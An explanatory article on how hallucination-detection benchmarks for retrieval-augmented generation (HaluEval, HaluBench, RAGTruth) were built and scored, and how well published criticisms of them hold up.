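# Why existing hallucination-detection benchmarks fall short for retrieval-augmented generation

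## What does a hallucination detector do, and how is it scored?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a request, and a language model writes an answer from them. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using RAG: a language model on its own cannot answer questions about events after its training, and it is poor at recalling facts that its training text rarely mentioned. The fetched text is called the context. Models sometimes add details that are not in the context or state things that contradict it. In RAG, both errors are called hallucinations.

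A hallucination detector is a model or procedure that takes a context and an answer and reports whether the answer contains a hallucination. Developers use detectors to block bad answers before users see them, or to compare two versions of a system. They choose between detectors by comparing scores on detection benchmarks, which are collections of context-and-answer pairs with each answer labeled faithful or hallucinated. Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) argued in *HalluMix* that the existing benchmarks do not resemble the work detectors do in practice.

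### One request, start to finish

A RAG request consists of a question, the context that the system retrieves for it, and the answer that the model writes. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of answers from six language models, includes a typical example. The question was how to prepare for an ultrasound, and the context was three passages from web pages. According to one passage, 17 weeks of pregnancy is the earliest reliable time to learn the baby's sex, and 3D ultrasounds are done between weeks 20 and 32, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30.

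The model's answer got the 17 weeks right, but it then advised booking a 3D scan between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which contradicts the passage. The error is small and easy to miss because both numbers appear in the context and only the claim about them is wrong.

A statement is unsupported if the context neither confirms nor contradicts it. Suppose the answer had also recommended drinking water before the scan, and none of the three passages mentioned water. The advice may be good, but a reader couldn't verify it from the passages. Niu and colleagues give real examples from restaurant descriptions. One restaurant's data listed takeout, and a model wrote that customers could enjoy "takeout and delivery". In another case, a reviewer had praised a happy hour, and a model added that it ran daily from 4 to 7 pm.

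### Faithful does not mean true

Detectors for RAG test faithfulness, which is whether an answer agrees with its context. Factuality is whether the answer agrees with the world. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, treat unfaithful and non-factual answers as separate kinds of hallucination. An answer can be faithful but false if its context is wrong, or true but unsupported by its context.

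A faithful answer can be false or useless. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the detector of that name and the benchmark HaluBench, counts an answer as faithful if it agrees with the context, even when the answer is wrong because the system retrieved the wrong document. A detector that labels such an answer faithful is correct by this definition, even though the answer misinforms the user.

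A true answer can also be unfaithful. Niu and colleagues labelled information as hallucinated if the context did not mention it, even if it might be correct. They reasoned that models often get detailed facts wrong when they work from memory, and that RAG developers usually instruct them not to rely on it. They marked these cases separately so that teams with a looser standard could exclude them. These cases make up 13.5 per cent of all the hallucinated passages in RAGTruth, and by the paper's counts about 29 per cent of those in question answering, so a team that only cares about truth would disagree with a fair number of the labels.

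The difference between contradicted and unsupported content also matters. Huang and colleagues call the first intrinsic hallucination and the second extrinsic, as does *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026). Ravi and colleagues use the same two words for unfaithful and untrue answers, so "contradicted" and "unsupported" are safer terms. In RAGTruth, unsupported content is much more common than contradicted content, especially in question answering, so a detector that looks only for contradictions will miss most hallucinations.

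*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured faithfulness with a metric from the evaluation toolkit DeepEval that penalizes only claims that contradict the context. The systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved documents. Without documents, the score rose to 0.978 because there was no context to contradict. Lynx uses a stricter rule. Its prompt, reprinted in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), says to fail an answer that either contradicts the document or adds to it.

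### How detectors work

The simplest detector is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt. The prompt contains the context, the answer and the question of whether the context supports the answer. The judge needs no training, but its accuracy depends a good deal on the prompt's wording. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried three prompts with GPT-4o on the same RAGTruth summaries, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on faithful answers) ranged from 76 to 85 per cent.

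Fine-tuned classifiers are models trained for this one task. Ravi and colleagues made Lynx by training a large and a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on 2,400 examples to output PASS or FAIL with its reasoning. Vectara's HHEM is much smaller, with 110 million parameters in its open version, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to be faithful. The detector in *MiniCheck* (2024) compares each sentence of an answer with each document and accepts the sentence if at least one document supports it.

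Ragas, which Es and colleagues built, uses a language model to break an answer into short statements and check each one against the context. The score is the share of statements that pass, so an answer with four statements, one of them unsupported, scores 0.75. Emery and colleagues counted any answer scoring below 1 as hallucinated, while Ravi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, so this answer would count as hallucinated in the first paper but not in the second.

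SelfCheckGPT asks a model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. According to Es and colleagues, the idea is that the answers will tend to be similar where they are factual and vary where they are not. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that such methods require 5 to 20 generations per query, which takes extra computing. In RAG, the method can also miss errors when a model misreads a passage the same way every time, because the answers will agree with each other.

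The remaining detectors use numbers from inside the model that wrote the answer. Some use the probability the model gave to each word, on the theory that low probabilities signal guesswork. Others train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activations. Commercial models often do not expose these numbers through their interfaces, so *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) proposes running the source, question and answer through a small open model and reading the activations there instead.

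Knowing a detector's family is not enough to tell how good it is. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors that need only the generated text, its probabilities or the model's internal states, on 17 datasets ranging from question answering to code. No family came first everywhere. On one small Llama model, each of the three families averaged 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing, while two detectors that read internal states scored 0.75 and 0.57. Someone choosing a detector therefore has to look at test results and know how to read them.

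### What the scores mean

Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 answers, of which 200 contain a hallucination. A detector flags 250 answers, with these results:

| | Hallucinated | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated: 150 out of 250, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags: 150 out of 200, or 0.75. The two pull against each other, since a detector that flags more answers will usually catch more errors and also raise more false alarms. F1 combines them into one number, their harmonic mean:

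F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.67. Accuracy, the share of all answers that the detector classifies correctly, is (150 + 700) / 1,000, or 0.85. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never flags anything would score 0.80 on this set. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the detector's success rate on hallucinated answers (0.75) with its success rate on faithful ones (0.875). The result is 0.81, compared with 0.50 for a detector that never flags anything.

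F1 has a similar weakness at the other end, and it matters more here because so many papers on hallucination detection report F1. Consider a detector that flags every answer. Its recall is 1, since it misses nothing. Its precision equals the prevalence, the share of answers in the set that are hallucinated. Writing p for prevalence:

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

A detector that flags every answer is useless, but its F1 is fairly high when hallucinations are common. In the question-answering part of *HaluEval* (2023), a benchmark for which ChatGPT was instructed to write the hallucinated samples, 50 per cent of the answers are hallucinated and the detector's F1 is 0.67. In TRIVIA+, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues introduced, 35 per cent are hallucinated and the F1 is 0.52. In the RAGTruth test split that Ravi and colleagues used, 160 of the 900 answers are hallucinated,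 just under 18 per cent, and the F1 is 0.30.

So an F1 of 0.67 is respectable for the detector in the table, where flagging everything would score 0.33, but meaningless on HaluEval, where flagging everything would score about 0.67. The same problem appears in published results. Niu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 as a judge on RAGTruth's question-answering test set and reported an F1 of 0.31, about what it would have scored by flagging every answer. Its recall was 0.84, but its precision was only 0.19.

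Prevalence also affects the F1 of detectors that work. The table has 800 faithful answers and 200 hallucinated ones. If there were 800 hallucinated answers instead, and the detector still caught three quarters of them with the same 100 false alarms, its precision would rise to 0.86 and its F1 to 0.80, although the detector had not changed. F1 scores from benchmarks with different prevalence are therefore not directly comparable.

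AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this difficulty. It applies to detectors that give each answer a suspicion score, and it is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. Suppose three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two faithful ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. Adding more hallucinated answers of the same kind would barely change the AUROC. The counts in the table are not enough to calculate it, because they show only how many answers scored above one cut-off.

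*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for the same judge, GPT-5.4-mini, on two parts of RAGTruth. The judge's AUROC was 0.89 on question answering and 0.87 on data-to-text, a task in which models write descriptions of businesses from structured data. Its F1 was 0.60 on question answering and 0.86 on data-to-text. The judge is therefore far better at data-to-text when measured by F1, but slightly worse when measured by AUROC. Prevalence probably accounts for much of the gap in F1, as 29 per cent of the question-answering responses in RAGTruth contain a hallucination, compared with 69 per cent of the data-to-text responses.

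AUROC is of limited use for judges that return only a yes or a no, and even a good AUROC leaves open where to set the cut-off between answers to flag and answers to let through. That choice can greatly change how a detector behaves. Chen and colleagues set SelfCheckGPT's cut-off to maximise F1, and on RAGTruth one version had a recall of 0.94, a precision of 0.21 and an accuracy of 0.36. When hallucinations are rare and a detector separates them poorly from other answers, flagging nearly everything can give the best F1.

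All of these scores are for whole answers. A harder test is to mark the exact words that are wrong. Niu and colleagues score this by the character-level overlap between the detector's marks and those of human annotators. GPT-4-turbo's F1 on RAGTruth was 0.63 for whole answers and 0.28 for marked passages.

### The case against the benchmarks

Using the metrics above means accepting the benchmark's examples, and Emery and colleagues object to those examples. They object to the source of the errors, because existing benchmarks are "often synthetically generated", and to the task, because the benchmarks are "narrowly focused on extractive question answering", where the correct answer is a short piece of text copied from a passage. They add that in many cases this answer is a single word from a single context, whereas RAG systems typically work from a list of documents and reply in full sentences.

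Es and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests of RAG systems usually relied on short extracted answers, which might not represent real use. A benchmark of one-word answers, for example, would not test whether a detector can find one bad claim in a paragraph of good ones. Niu and colleagues wrote that most detection datasets were synthetic, and that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones, which are errors a model makes when asked for a correct answer. If so, a detector could score well by recognizing patterns specific to the method that generated the artificial errors.

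Emery and colleagues work at Quotient AI, which has its own detector, and they offer HalluMix as a replacement for the benchmarks they criticise. That is a reason to check their complaint, but not to dismiss it. They direct it at HaluEval, HaluBench and RAGTruth together, though these benchmarks are not much alike. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* places HaluEval and HaluBench among the benchmarks with machine-written errors and RAGTruth among those with natural model outputs, so at least the first part of the complaint cannot apply equally to all three. The sections below test each part against each benchmark.

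## How were HaluEval and HaluBench built?

HaluEval and HaluBench adapt existing question-answering datasets. These datasets contain questions, passages and correct answers but no hallucinations, so language models wrote wrong answers for both benchmarks. HaluBench also takes two thirds of its items from HaluEval, and all of those items come from the HotpotQA dataset.

### HotpotQA

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HotpotQA* to test whether a system could combine facts from different documents. They showed paid online workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asked for a multi-hop question, meaning one that required both paragraphs to answer. In most pairs, a hyperlink connected the two articles. The rest covered similar things from the same list, such as two bands, which workers could compare. The workers also gave the answer and marked the sentences that supported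 it. The team collected 112,779 valid examples.

One question asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The article on Mother Love Bone identifies him as its singer, Andrew Wood. The article on another album, "Return to Olympus", says that Wood had earlier sung for Malfunkshun. The full answer is one word, "Malfunkshun".

HotpotQA answers are generally short. A system either copies a span from the text or answers yes or no. Of 100 answers that Yang and colleagues examined, 30 were people, 13 were groups or organizations, and 10 were places. Dates, numbers and titles made up much of the rest. The complaint about extractive question answering therefore applies to HotpotQA, HaluEval's source, as well as to HaluEval.

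The complaint about a single context does not apply to HotpotQA. Yang and colleagues estimated that only about 6 per cent of the test questions they sampled could be answered from one paragraph. In one version of the test, they mixed the two paragraphs needed to answer each question with eight irrelevant ones, which is closer to what a RAG system retrieves.

HaluEval removed most of this difficulty by giving each question one short block of text, called "knowledge", with the relevant facts already side by side. Chen and colleagues measured these blocks at a median of 321 characters and a maximum of 1,557. The two paragraphs in the Malfunkshun example run to about 800 characters. HaluEval also sampled from HotpotQA's training questions, about a fifth of which Yang and colleagues had classed as mostly answerable from one paragraph. A random sample of 10,000 would include around 2,000 such questions.

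### How ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's errors

Researchers, mostly at Renmin University of China, built *HaluEval* to test how well language models recognize hallucinations. For the question-answering part, they drew 10,000 items from HotpotQA. For each item, they gave ChatGPT the passage, the question and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer.

Their instruction described four kinds of wrong answer, each with worked examples. The answer could contradict the passage or invent something, misunderstand the question, be too general or too specific, or draw a conclusion that the passage did not support. In one example, the passage describes a byway near Morehead, Kentucky, that drivers can reach from U.S. Highway 60, the historic Midland Trail. The question is which highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as Midland Trail. The right answer is "U.S. Highway 60",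 and the sample wrong answer is "U.S. Highway 70".

ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to every question. For the "one-pass" answer, it received the whole instruction at once. For the "conversational" answer, the researchers gave it the instruction one part at a time and made sure it could follow each part. They expected the two methods to produce different kinds of mistakes.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to pick the correct one of its two answers, and showed it examples in which one option was correct. Since both of its answers were wrong, they expected it to pick the one that looked more like a right answer. They kept that one and discarded the other. For example, they kept "Labour Party" as the answer to a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative".

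The instruction also allowed the wrong answer to be up to about five words longer than the right one, which is a large difference when the right answer is a name. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that the wrong answers average 66 characters and the right ones 14, so length alone is enough to identify many of the wrong answers.

More than half of the errors, 5,102 of 10,000, follow the "too general or too specific" pattern. This pattern is an odd fit for a test of faithfulness, because an answer can follow it and still be faithful to the passage. Suppose a passage says that a band formed in Seattle, Washington, and the question asks for the city. "Washington State" is too general to be a good answer, but the passage supports it. ChatGPT may often have written something false anyway, because the instructions also required a factually incorrect answer.

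The result is 10,000 questions with one right and one wrong answer each, or 20,000 labelled answers. HaluEval tested models by picking one of the two answers at random for each question and asking whether it contained a hallucination. In the main test, the model was given only the question and the answer, without the passage, so it had to rely on knowledge from its training. ChatGPT got 62.59 per cent right in this test and 76.83 per cent when it was also given facts from Wikipedia.

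HaluEval's best-known result is therefore about factuality. HaluEval became a test of faithfulness when others began to supply the passage as context. *CHORD* (2026) has language models write new answers from HaluEval's passages and uses ChatGPT's old wrong answers only to help grade them. Readers need to check which of these tests a HaluEval score came from.

### The rest of HaluEval

HaluEval also has 10,000 dialogue items and 10,000 news summaries, which ChatGPT corrupted in much the same way. In the dialogues, it mostly replaced a name with a similar one. If the right reply named Christopher Nolan as a film's director, the wrong one might name Steven Spielberg. In the summaries, it added details that the article did not support, made up false ones or contradicted the article. The complaint about synthetic errors applies to these 20,000 items, but the complaint about question answering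 does not. They have had little influence on RAG evaluation, since Chen and colleagues, Ravi and colleagues and *CHORD* all used only the question-answering part.

Critics often overlook another 5,000 items, which contain errors ChatGPT made without being prompted to. The researchers started with 52,000 general instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca and had ChatGPT respond to each one three times. They kept the 5,000 instructions whose responses differed most, on the theory that a model contradicts itself more when it is making things up. Three people then judged each response, using a search engine where necessary, and the majority decided the label. They found hallucinations in 977 responses, or 19.5 per cent. In one of these, ChatGPT said the oldest photo of a cat was an 1840 daguerreotype by Antoine Claudet.

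HaluEval is therefore not entirely synthetic. But these 5,000 items have no retrieved context, so anyone using them to test faithfulness must first find documents to check the responses against. The 19.5 per cent is also not ChatGPT's general error rate at the time, because HaluEval deliberately selected instructions that were likely to cause hallucinations.

### HaluBench

Ravi and colleagues released HaluBench in 2024 with their detector, Lynx. They objected that HaluEval and RAGTruth covered few subjects and left out specialized fields such as finance and medicine. They drew on four more question-answering datasets: FinanceBench (company financial documents), DROP (reading comprehension that involves counting and comparing), COVID-QA (scientific articles) and PubMedQA (abstracts of medical papers).

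They took 1,000 questions from each. For 500 they kept the correct (gold) answer. For the other 500 they gave GPT-4o the question, the gold answer and the passage, and asked how to change the answer subtly to make it wrong. The new answer still had to look valid, but a reader who checked the passage had to be able to see the error.

These changes can be very small. In one item from DROP, the passage describes an American football game in which the Kansas City kicker made a 42-yard field goal and the Rams' kicker made a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the altered answer is "Rams". To catch the error, a detector has to find both kicks and compare their distances.

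GPT-4o edited existing answers for HaluBench, while ChatGPT wrote new ones for HaluEval. Editing should leave an answer's length and style mostly intact. However, GPT-4o had to produce answers that were wrong according to the passage, so its errors should mostly be contradictions, which are a minority of the natural errors in RAGTruth.

Ravi and colleagues completed HaluBench by adding HaluEval's 10,000 questions and 900 answers from RAGTruth. The table combines their figures with the count of HaluEval answers given in *From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

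| Source | Items | Hallucinated | Where the errors come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | 5,010 | Written by ChatGPT |
| RAGTruth | 900 | 160 | Natural |
| FinanceBench | 1,000 | 500 | Edited by GPT-4o |
| DROP | 1,000 | 500 | Edited by GPT-4o |
| COVID-QA | 1,000 | 500 | Edited by GPT-4o |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 500 | Edited by GPT-4o |
| Total | 14,900 | 7,170 | |

HaluEval supplies 67 per cent of HaluBench's items. Finance and medicine, its main selling point, make up about 20 per cent, counting COVID-QA as medicine. Only 160 of the 7,170 hallucinated answers (about 2 per cent) are natural.

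### What Lynx's lead over GPT-4o means

Ravi and colleagues reported that the larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Lynx was 87.4 per cent accurate on HaluBench and GPT-4o was 86.5 per cent accurate. Each figure is a plain average of the scores on the six subsets, so RAGTruth's 900 items count as much as HaluEval's 10,000. Weighting every item equally would give 88.0 for Lynx and 87.4 for GPT-4o, so the averaging method makes little difference to this comparison. The paper's overall scores for Anthropic's Claude models and for Ragas do not match a plain average, so comparisons with them are harder to interpret.

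Lynx's training data matter more. Ravi and colleagues trained it on 2,400 examples, 600 each from RAGTruth, DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA. They report that half of the examples had answers altered in the same way as those in HaluBench. The examples came from the training portions of these datasets, so Lynx was not trained on the test questions. But it was trained on the same kinds of text and the same kind of error, which gave it an advantage over GPT-4o.

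The accuracies below are percentages. The first column of scores is for Llama 3 70B, the model that Ravi and colleagues turned into Lynx.

| Subset | Llama 3 70B | Lynx 70B | GPT-4o | Source in Lynx's training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 87.0 | 88.4 | 87.9 | No |
| RAGTruth | 83.8 | 80.2 | 84.3 | Yes |
| FinanceBench | 72.7 | 81.4 | 85.3 | No |
| DROP | 69.4 | 86.4 | 84.3 | Yes |
| COVID-QA | 85.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 | Yes |
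| PubMedQA | 82.6 | 90.4 | 82.1 | Yes |
| Overall | 80.1 | 87.4 | 86.5 | |

Lynx clearly beats GPT-4o on only three subsets, all of which contain errors introduced by editing and draw on sources that Lynx trained on. It leads by 8.3 points on PubMedQA, the result that Patronus AI (2024), which released Lynx, listed first in its launch announcement. Without PubMedQA, GPT-4o would lead overall by 87.4 to 86.8. The two sources new to Lynx were HaluEval, where it leads GPT-4o by half a point, and FinanceBench, where it trails by about four points.

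Training raised Lynx's accuracy on FinanceBench almost nine points above Llama 3's, even though the training data included nothing from FinanceBench. Lynx evidently learned something that carries over to new subject matter. It may have become better at checking answers in general or at spotting GPT-4o's edits. Its accuracy on FinanceBench can't show which, because the errors there are also GPT-4o's edits.

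RAGTruth is the only subset with natural errors, and training made the model worse on it. The trained model's accuracy there, 80.2 per cent, is below the 82.2 per cent that a detector would get by never flagging anything, since 740 of the 900 answers are faithful. (A detector that catches some errors but also raises false alarms may still be worth having.) Ravi and colleagues noticed the drop and trained another version with 2,000 more RAGTruth examples. That version scored 85.8 per cent on RAGTruth, above GPT-4o, but did slightly worse than the first version on the four edited subsets. These changes are good evidence that the scores depend heavily on which datasets the training examples come from.

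Liu and colleagues later retested the smaller Lynx, with 8 billion parameters, against newer models. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for faithful ones. Across HaluBench's six subsets, Lynx averages 78.7 and OpenAI's o4-mini, given only a prompt, averages 83.4, though Lynx scores higher on HaluEval, COVID-QA and PubMedQA. Weighting the subset scores by number of items puts Lynx slightly ahead, 83.8 to 83.4, because HaluEval then dominates the average.

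The company where Ravi and colleagues developed Lynx has since retired it as a product. HaluBench remains in use, as the retest shows.

### Why the builders wrote their own errors

Ravi and colleagues edited answers because their four additional datasets contained no unfaithful ones. Having language models answer the questions and then looking for mistakes would have taken far more work. About 18 per cent of the RAGTruth answers they used contain a hallucination. At that rate, someone would have to check around 2,800 answers to find 500 with hallucinations, and repeat this for every dataset, whereas GPT-4o can produce 500 by editing 500 correct answers.

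Natural errors can be even rarer. In a search for data to test its own detector, *Chainpoll* found that ChatGPT "almost never hallucinated" on one reading-comprehension dataset, NarrativeQA. Finding the 977 hallucinated responses in HaluEval's human-labelled part took 15,000 individual judgments, even after the researchers had selected the instructions most likely to produce hallucinations. They described the labelling as very challenging and chose their thirty annotators by comparing candidates' labels with their own.

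Chen and colleagues favour natural errors. They accept that benchmark builders usually plant errors to reduce cost, but doubt that planting gives reliable labels. A model may fail to hallucinate when told to, and a supposedly clean answer may contain a hallucination. HaluEval's builders acknowledged part of this problem when they wrote that their samples still needed quality control.

Planted errors have the advantage of allowing controlled comparisons. In HaluEval, a researcher can compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question with the same passage, so only the answer differs. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* points out that benchmarks of natural outputs lack such controlled pairs. HaluBench mostly lacks them too, because it has one answer for each HaluEval question and its edited answers belong to different questions from its unedited ones.

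### How well the three complaints fit

Emery and colleagues' criticisms apply almost completely to the question-answering part of HaluEval. Ravi and colleagues limited HaluBench to question answering, because workers mostly use RAG through chat interfaces, and left summaries for later. HaluBench is still more varied, since some of its questions require a calculation and PubMedQA's answers are explanations in full sentences. But two thirds of it has the same weaknesses as HaluEval.

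| Complaint | HaluEval, question-answering part | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are synthetic | Yes. ChatGPT wrote all 10,000. HaluEval's natural errors are in a separate part without retrieved context. | Almost entirely. 7,010 of 7,170 are synthetic, and the other 160 come from RAGTruth. |
| The task is extractive question answering | Yes, apart from some yes-or-no questions. HaluEval's dialogues and summaries are different tasks. | Mostly. Every item is question answering, but FinanceBench, DROP, PubMedQA and RAGTruth include answers that a system cannot simply copy. |
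| Answers are short and come from one context | Yes. Right answers average 14 characters and the median context is 321. The facts often come from two articles, but the detector sees one block. | Mostly. HaluEval supplies 67 per cent of the items. PubMedQA and RAGTruth have longer answers, and RAGTruth's contexts combine several web passages. |

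## Does the criticism fit RAGTruth?

The criticism mostly does not fit RAGTruth. Emery and colleagues grouped it with HaluEval and HaluBench, but RAGTruth's errors all occurred naturally. Two thirds of its answers come from tasks other than question answering, and the average answer is 131 words long. RAGTruth's contexts are short, and most of its errors come from open models released in 2023, but the criticism mostly leaves out these weaknesses.

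### Construction

Niu and colleagues collected 2,965 inputs and gave each one to six language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. This produced 17,790 answers. The researchers did not ask the models to make mistakes. Their question-answering prompt instructed the models to rely strictly on the passages and to say so if the passages did not contain the answer. Their prompt for business descriptions instructed the models not to make up information.

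The questions came from MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions with retrieved passages. For data-to-text, the models wrote descriptions of restaurants and nightlife venues from Yelp records and up to three customer reviews. For summarization, they condensed CNN and Daily Mail articles and some newer stories.

| Task | Answers | Mean context (words) | Mean answer (words) | Answers with a hallucination |
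|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5,934 | 243 | 119 | 29.1% |
| Data-to-text | 6,198 | 354 | 159 | 68.6% |
| Summaries, CNN and Daily Mail | 3,768 | 648 | 124 | 30.9% |
| Summaries, recent news | 1,890 | 369 | 89 | 27.6% |
| All | 17,790 | 381 | 131 | 43.1% |

Even in the question-answering part, the models had three passages for each question and wrote a paragraph or more in their own words instead of extracting an answer. This is close to what a RAG system does.

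Two people with degrees in English, communications or a related field labelled each answer independently. They saw the context next to all six answers, marked the exact words that were wrong, and gave each span a type. They agreed on 91.8 per cent of whole answers and 78.8 per cent of spans, and a third person reviewed the cases where they differed considerably. Two people who each marked a random 43 per cent of answers as hallucinated would agree about half the time, so 91.8 per cent is well above chance.

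### The four types of error

The annotators sorted errors by whether they conflicted with the context or had no basis in it, and by whether they were evident or subtle. In the ultrasound answer described earlier, they marked "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures" as an evident conflict and left the correct advice about 17 weeks unmarked. Under answer-level scoring, a detector gets full credit for flagging this answer for any reason, but span-level scoring requires it to find that phrase.

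| Type | What the context says | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | About 500 injured people went to Kathmandu, mostly by road | A team airlifted them |
| Subtle conflict | A restaurant is so crowded that finding a table is a hassle | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | A couple divorced in 1968 | They later reconciled |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

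The detectors that Niu and colleagues tested found evident errors more easily than subtle ones. The text around an error is also mostly correct. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, a collection of span-labelled datasets, calculated that hallucinated words make up only 3 to 4 per cent of the average answer in RAGTruth's test set. In HaluEval's question-answering part, by contrast, the whole answer is usually a few words long and wrong.

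### Short contexts and easy questions

RAGTruth's contexts average 381 words, less than a printed page, and the longest is 1,749. In question answering, no context exceeds 509 words. *LettuceDetect* (2025), which introduced a detector trained on RAGTruth, reports a mean length of 801 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a maximum of 2,632 for the dataset's examples. A good score on RAGTruth therefore can't show that a detector can check an answer against a long contract or twenty retrieved documents.

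To make annotation easier, Niu and colleagues also chose only questions about daily life and kept only three passages for each. This was a sensible way to get reliable labels from non-specialists, but it means RAGTruth is of little use to a team whose system answers questions about tax law or drug interactions.

### Errors from 2023

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a third of the answers but only 807 of the 7,664 hallucinated ones, or about 10 per cent. The Llama 2 models wrote 64 per cent of the hallucinated answers and Mistral 7B wrote 25 per cent. RAGTruth therefore mostly tests whether a detector can recognize the mistakes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

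The shortage is worse for question answering, because 562 of the 807 answers are business descriptions. GPT-4 wrote just 48 hallucinated answers to questions in the whole benchmark, too few for a firm conclusion about how well a detector catches them.

The differences between models also give detectors a possible shortcut. In question answering, 52 per cent of the answers from the smallest Llama 2 model contain a hallucination, compared with 5 per cent of GPT-4's. By the paper's counts, a detector that ignored the passages and ranked answers only by which model wrote them would have an AUROC of about 0.73 on question answering. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports 0.72 for the open version of HHEM and 0.63 for a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on the same task. The comparison is rough, because the 0.73 covers the whole benchmark and published scores normally come from the test portion.

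A detector trained on RAGTruth could learn to recognize Llama's style, though none of this proves that any detector has. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that artifacts in the dataset may correlate with the labels. Reporting a detector's score separately for each model's answers would expose the problem, because recognizing a model's style doesn't help when the same model wrote every answer.

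One fix is to add answers from newer models. *LEMON* (2026) did this with Mistral Nemo 12B and two small Qwen2.5 models, using RAGTruth's original questions and contexts. A larger Qwen model labelled the new answers, so they lack the human labels that set RAGTruth apart. A manual check found that most of the flagged spans were real hallucinations, but that the labelling model's main fault was flagging too much, especially in question answering and data-to-text.

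### Two debatable labelling rules

The data-to-text task accounts for 4,254 of the 7,664 hallucinated answers, more than the other tasks combined, partly because of a rule about empty fields. When a Yelp record listed outdoor seating as "null", for example, models often wrote that the restaurant had none. Annotators marked such statements as hallucinations because the records normally use "False" or "No" for a negative, so "null" means the answer is unknown.

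The rule accounts for 1,642 of the marked spans in data-to-text, or 17.7 per cent. The share is much higher for GPT-4, at 209 of its 354 spans in the task, or 59 per cent. Across all three tasks, 43 per cent of the errors annotators marked in GPT-4's answers come from this rule, so RAGTruth contains even fewer ordinary GPT-4 errors than the totals suggest.

The rule is reasonable, but a detector needs to be given it. Niu and colleagues added a line to their data-to-text detection prompt explaining that null means unknown. Testing a judge without that line may measure how the judge handles empty fields. The dataset tags the affected spans, so users can remove them. Without them, data-to-text would still have the most errors, with 7,648 spans in 6,198 answers, compared with 2,927 spans in 5,934 answers for question answering.

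The other debatable rule counts true but unsupported statements as hallucinations. It affects a larger share of the marked spans in question answering than in the other two tasks.

### Detector scores from 2024 to 2026

In the original tests, GPT-4-turbo with a prompt had an overall F1 of 63.4. Niu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 13B on the benchmark's training portion, and it reached 78.7. They then used the trained detector to filter answers. For each test input, they took one answer from Llama 2 7B and one from Mistral 7B, and kept an answer only if the detector flagged no hallucination in it. The share of answers with a hallucination fell from 52.4 per cent under random choice to 19.3 per cent, although neither answer passed for 122 of the 450 inputs.

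These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter detector on RAGTruth and other data and reported an F1 of 81.8. Parchiev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and reported its results by task.

| Detector | Source | Fine-tuned on RAGTruth? | Question answering | Summaries | Data-to-text | Overall |
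|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Niu and colleagues | No | 48.6 | 47.6 | 78.3 | 63.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | Niu and colleagues | Yes | 68.2 | 59.1 | 88.1 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Parchiev and colleagues | No | 60.0 | 57.3 | 86.2 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Parchiev and colleagues | Yes | 71.4 | 71.6 | 91.0 | – |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | Kovács and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | 81.8 |

(The original paper prints 45.6 for GPT-4-turbo on question answering, but its precision and recall there give 48.6.)

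The high scores on data-to-text are weaker evidence of detection ability than they seem. GPT-4-turbo caught every hallucinated description, but its precision was 64 per cent, about what it would have scored by flagging every description. The biggest improvement since 2024 is on summaries, where the best fine-tuned score in the table rose by 12.5 points.

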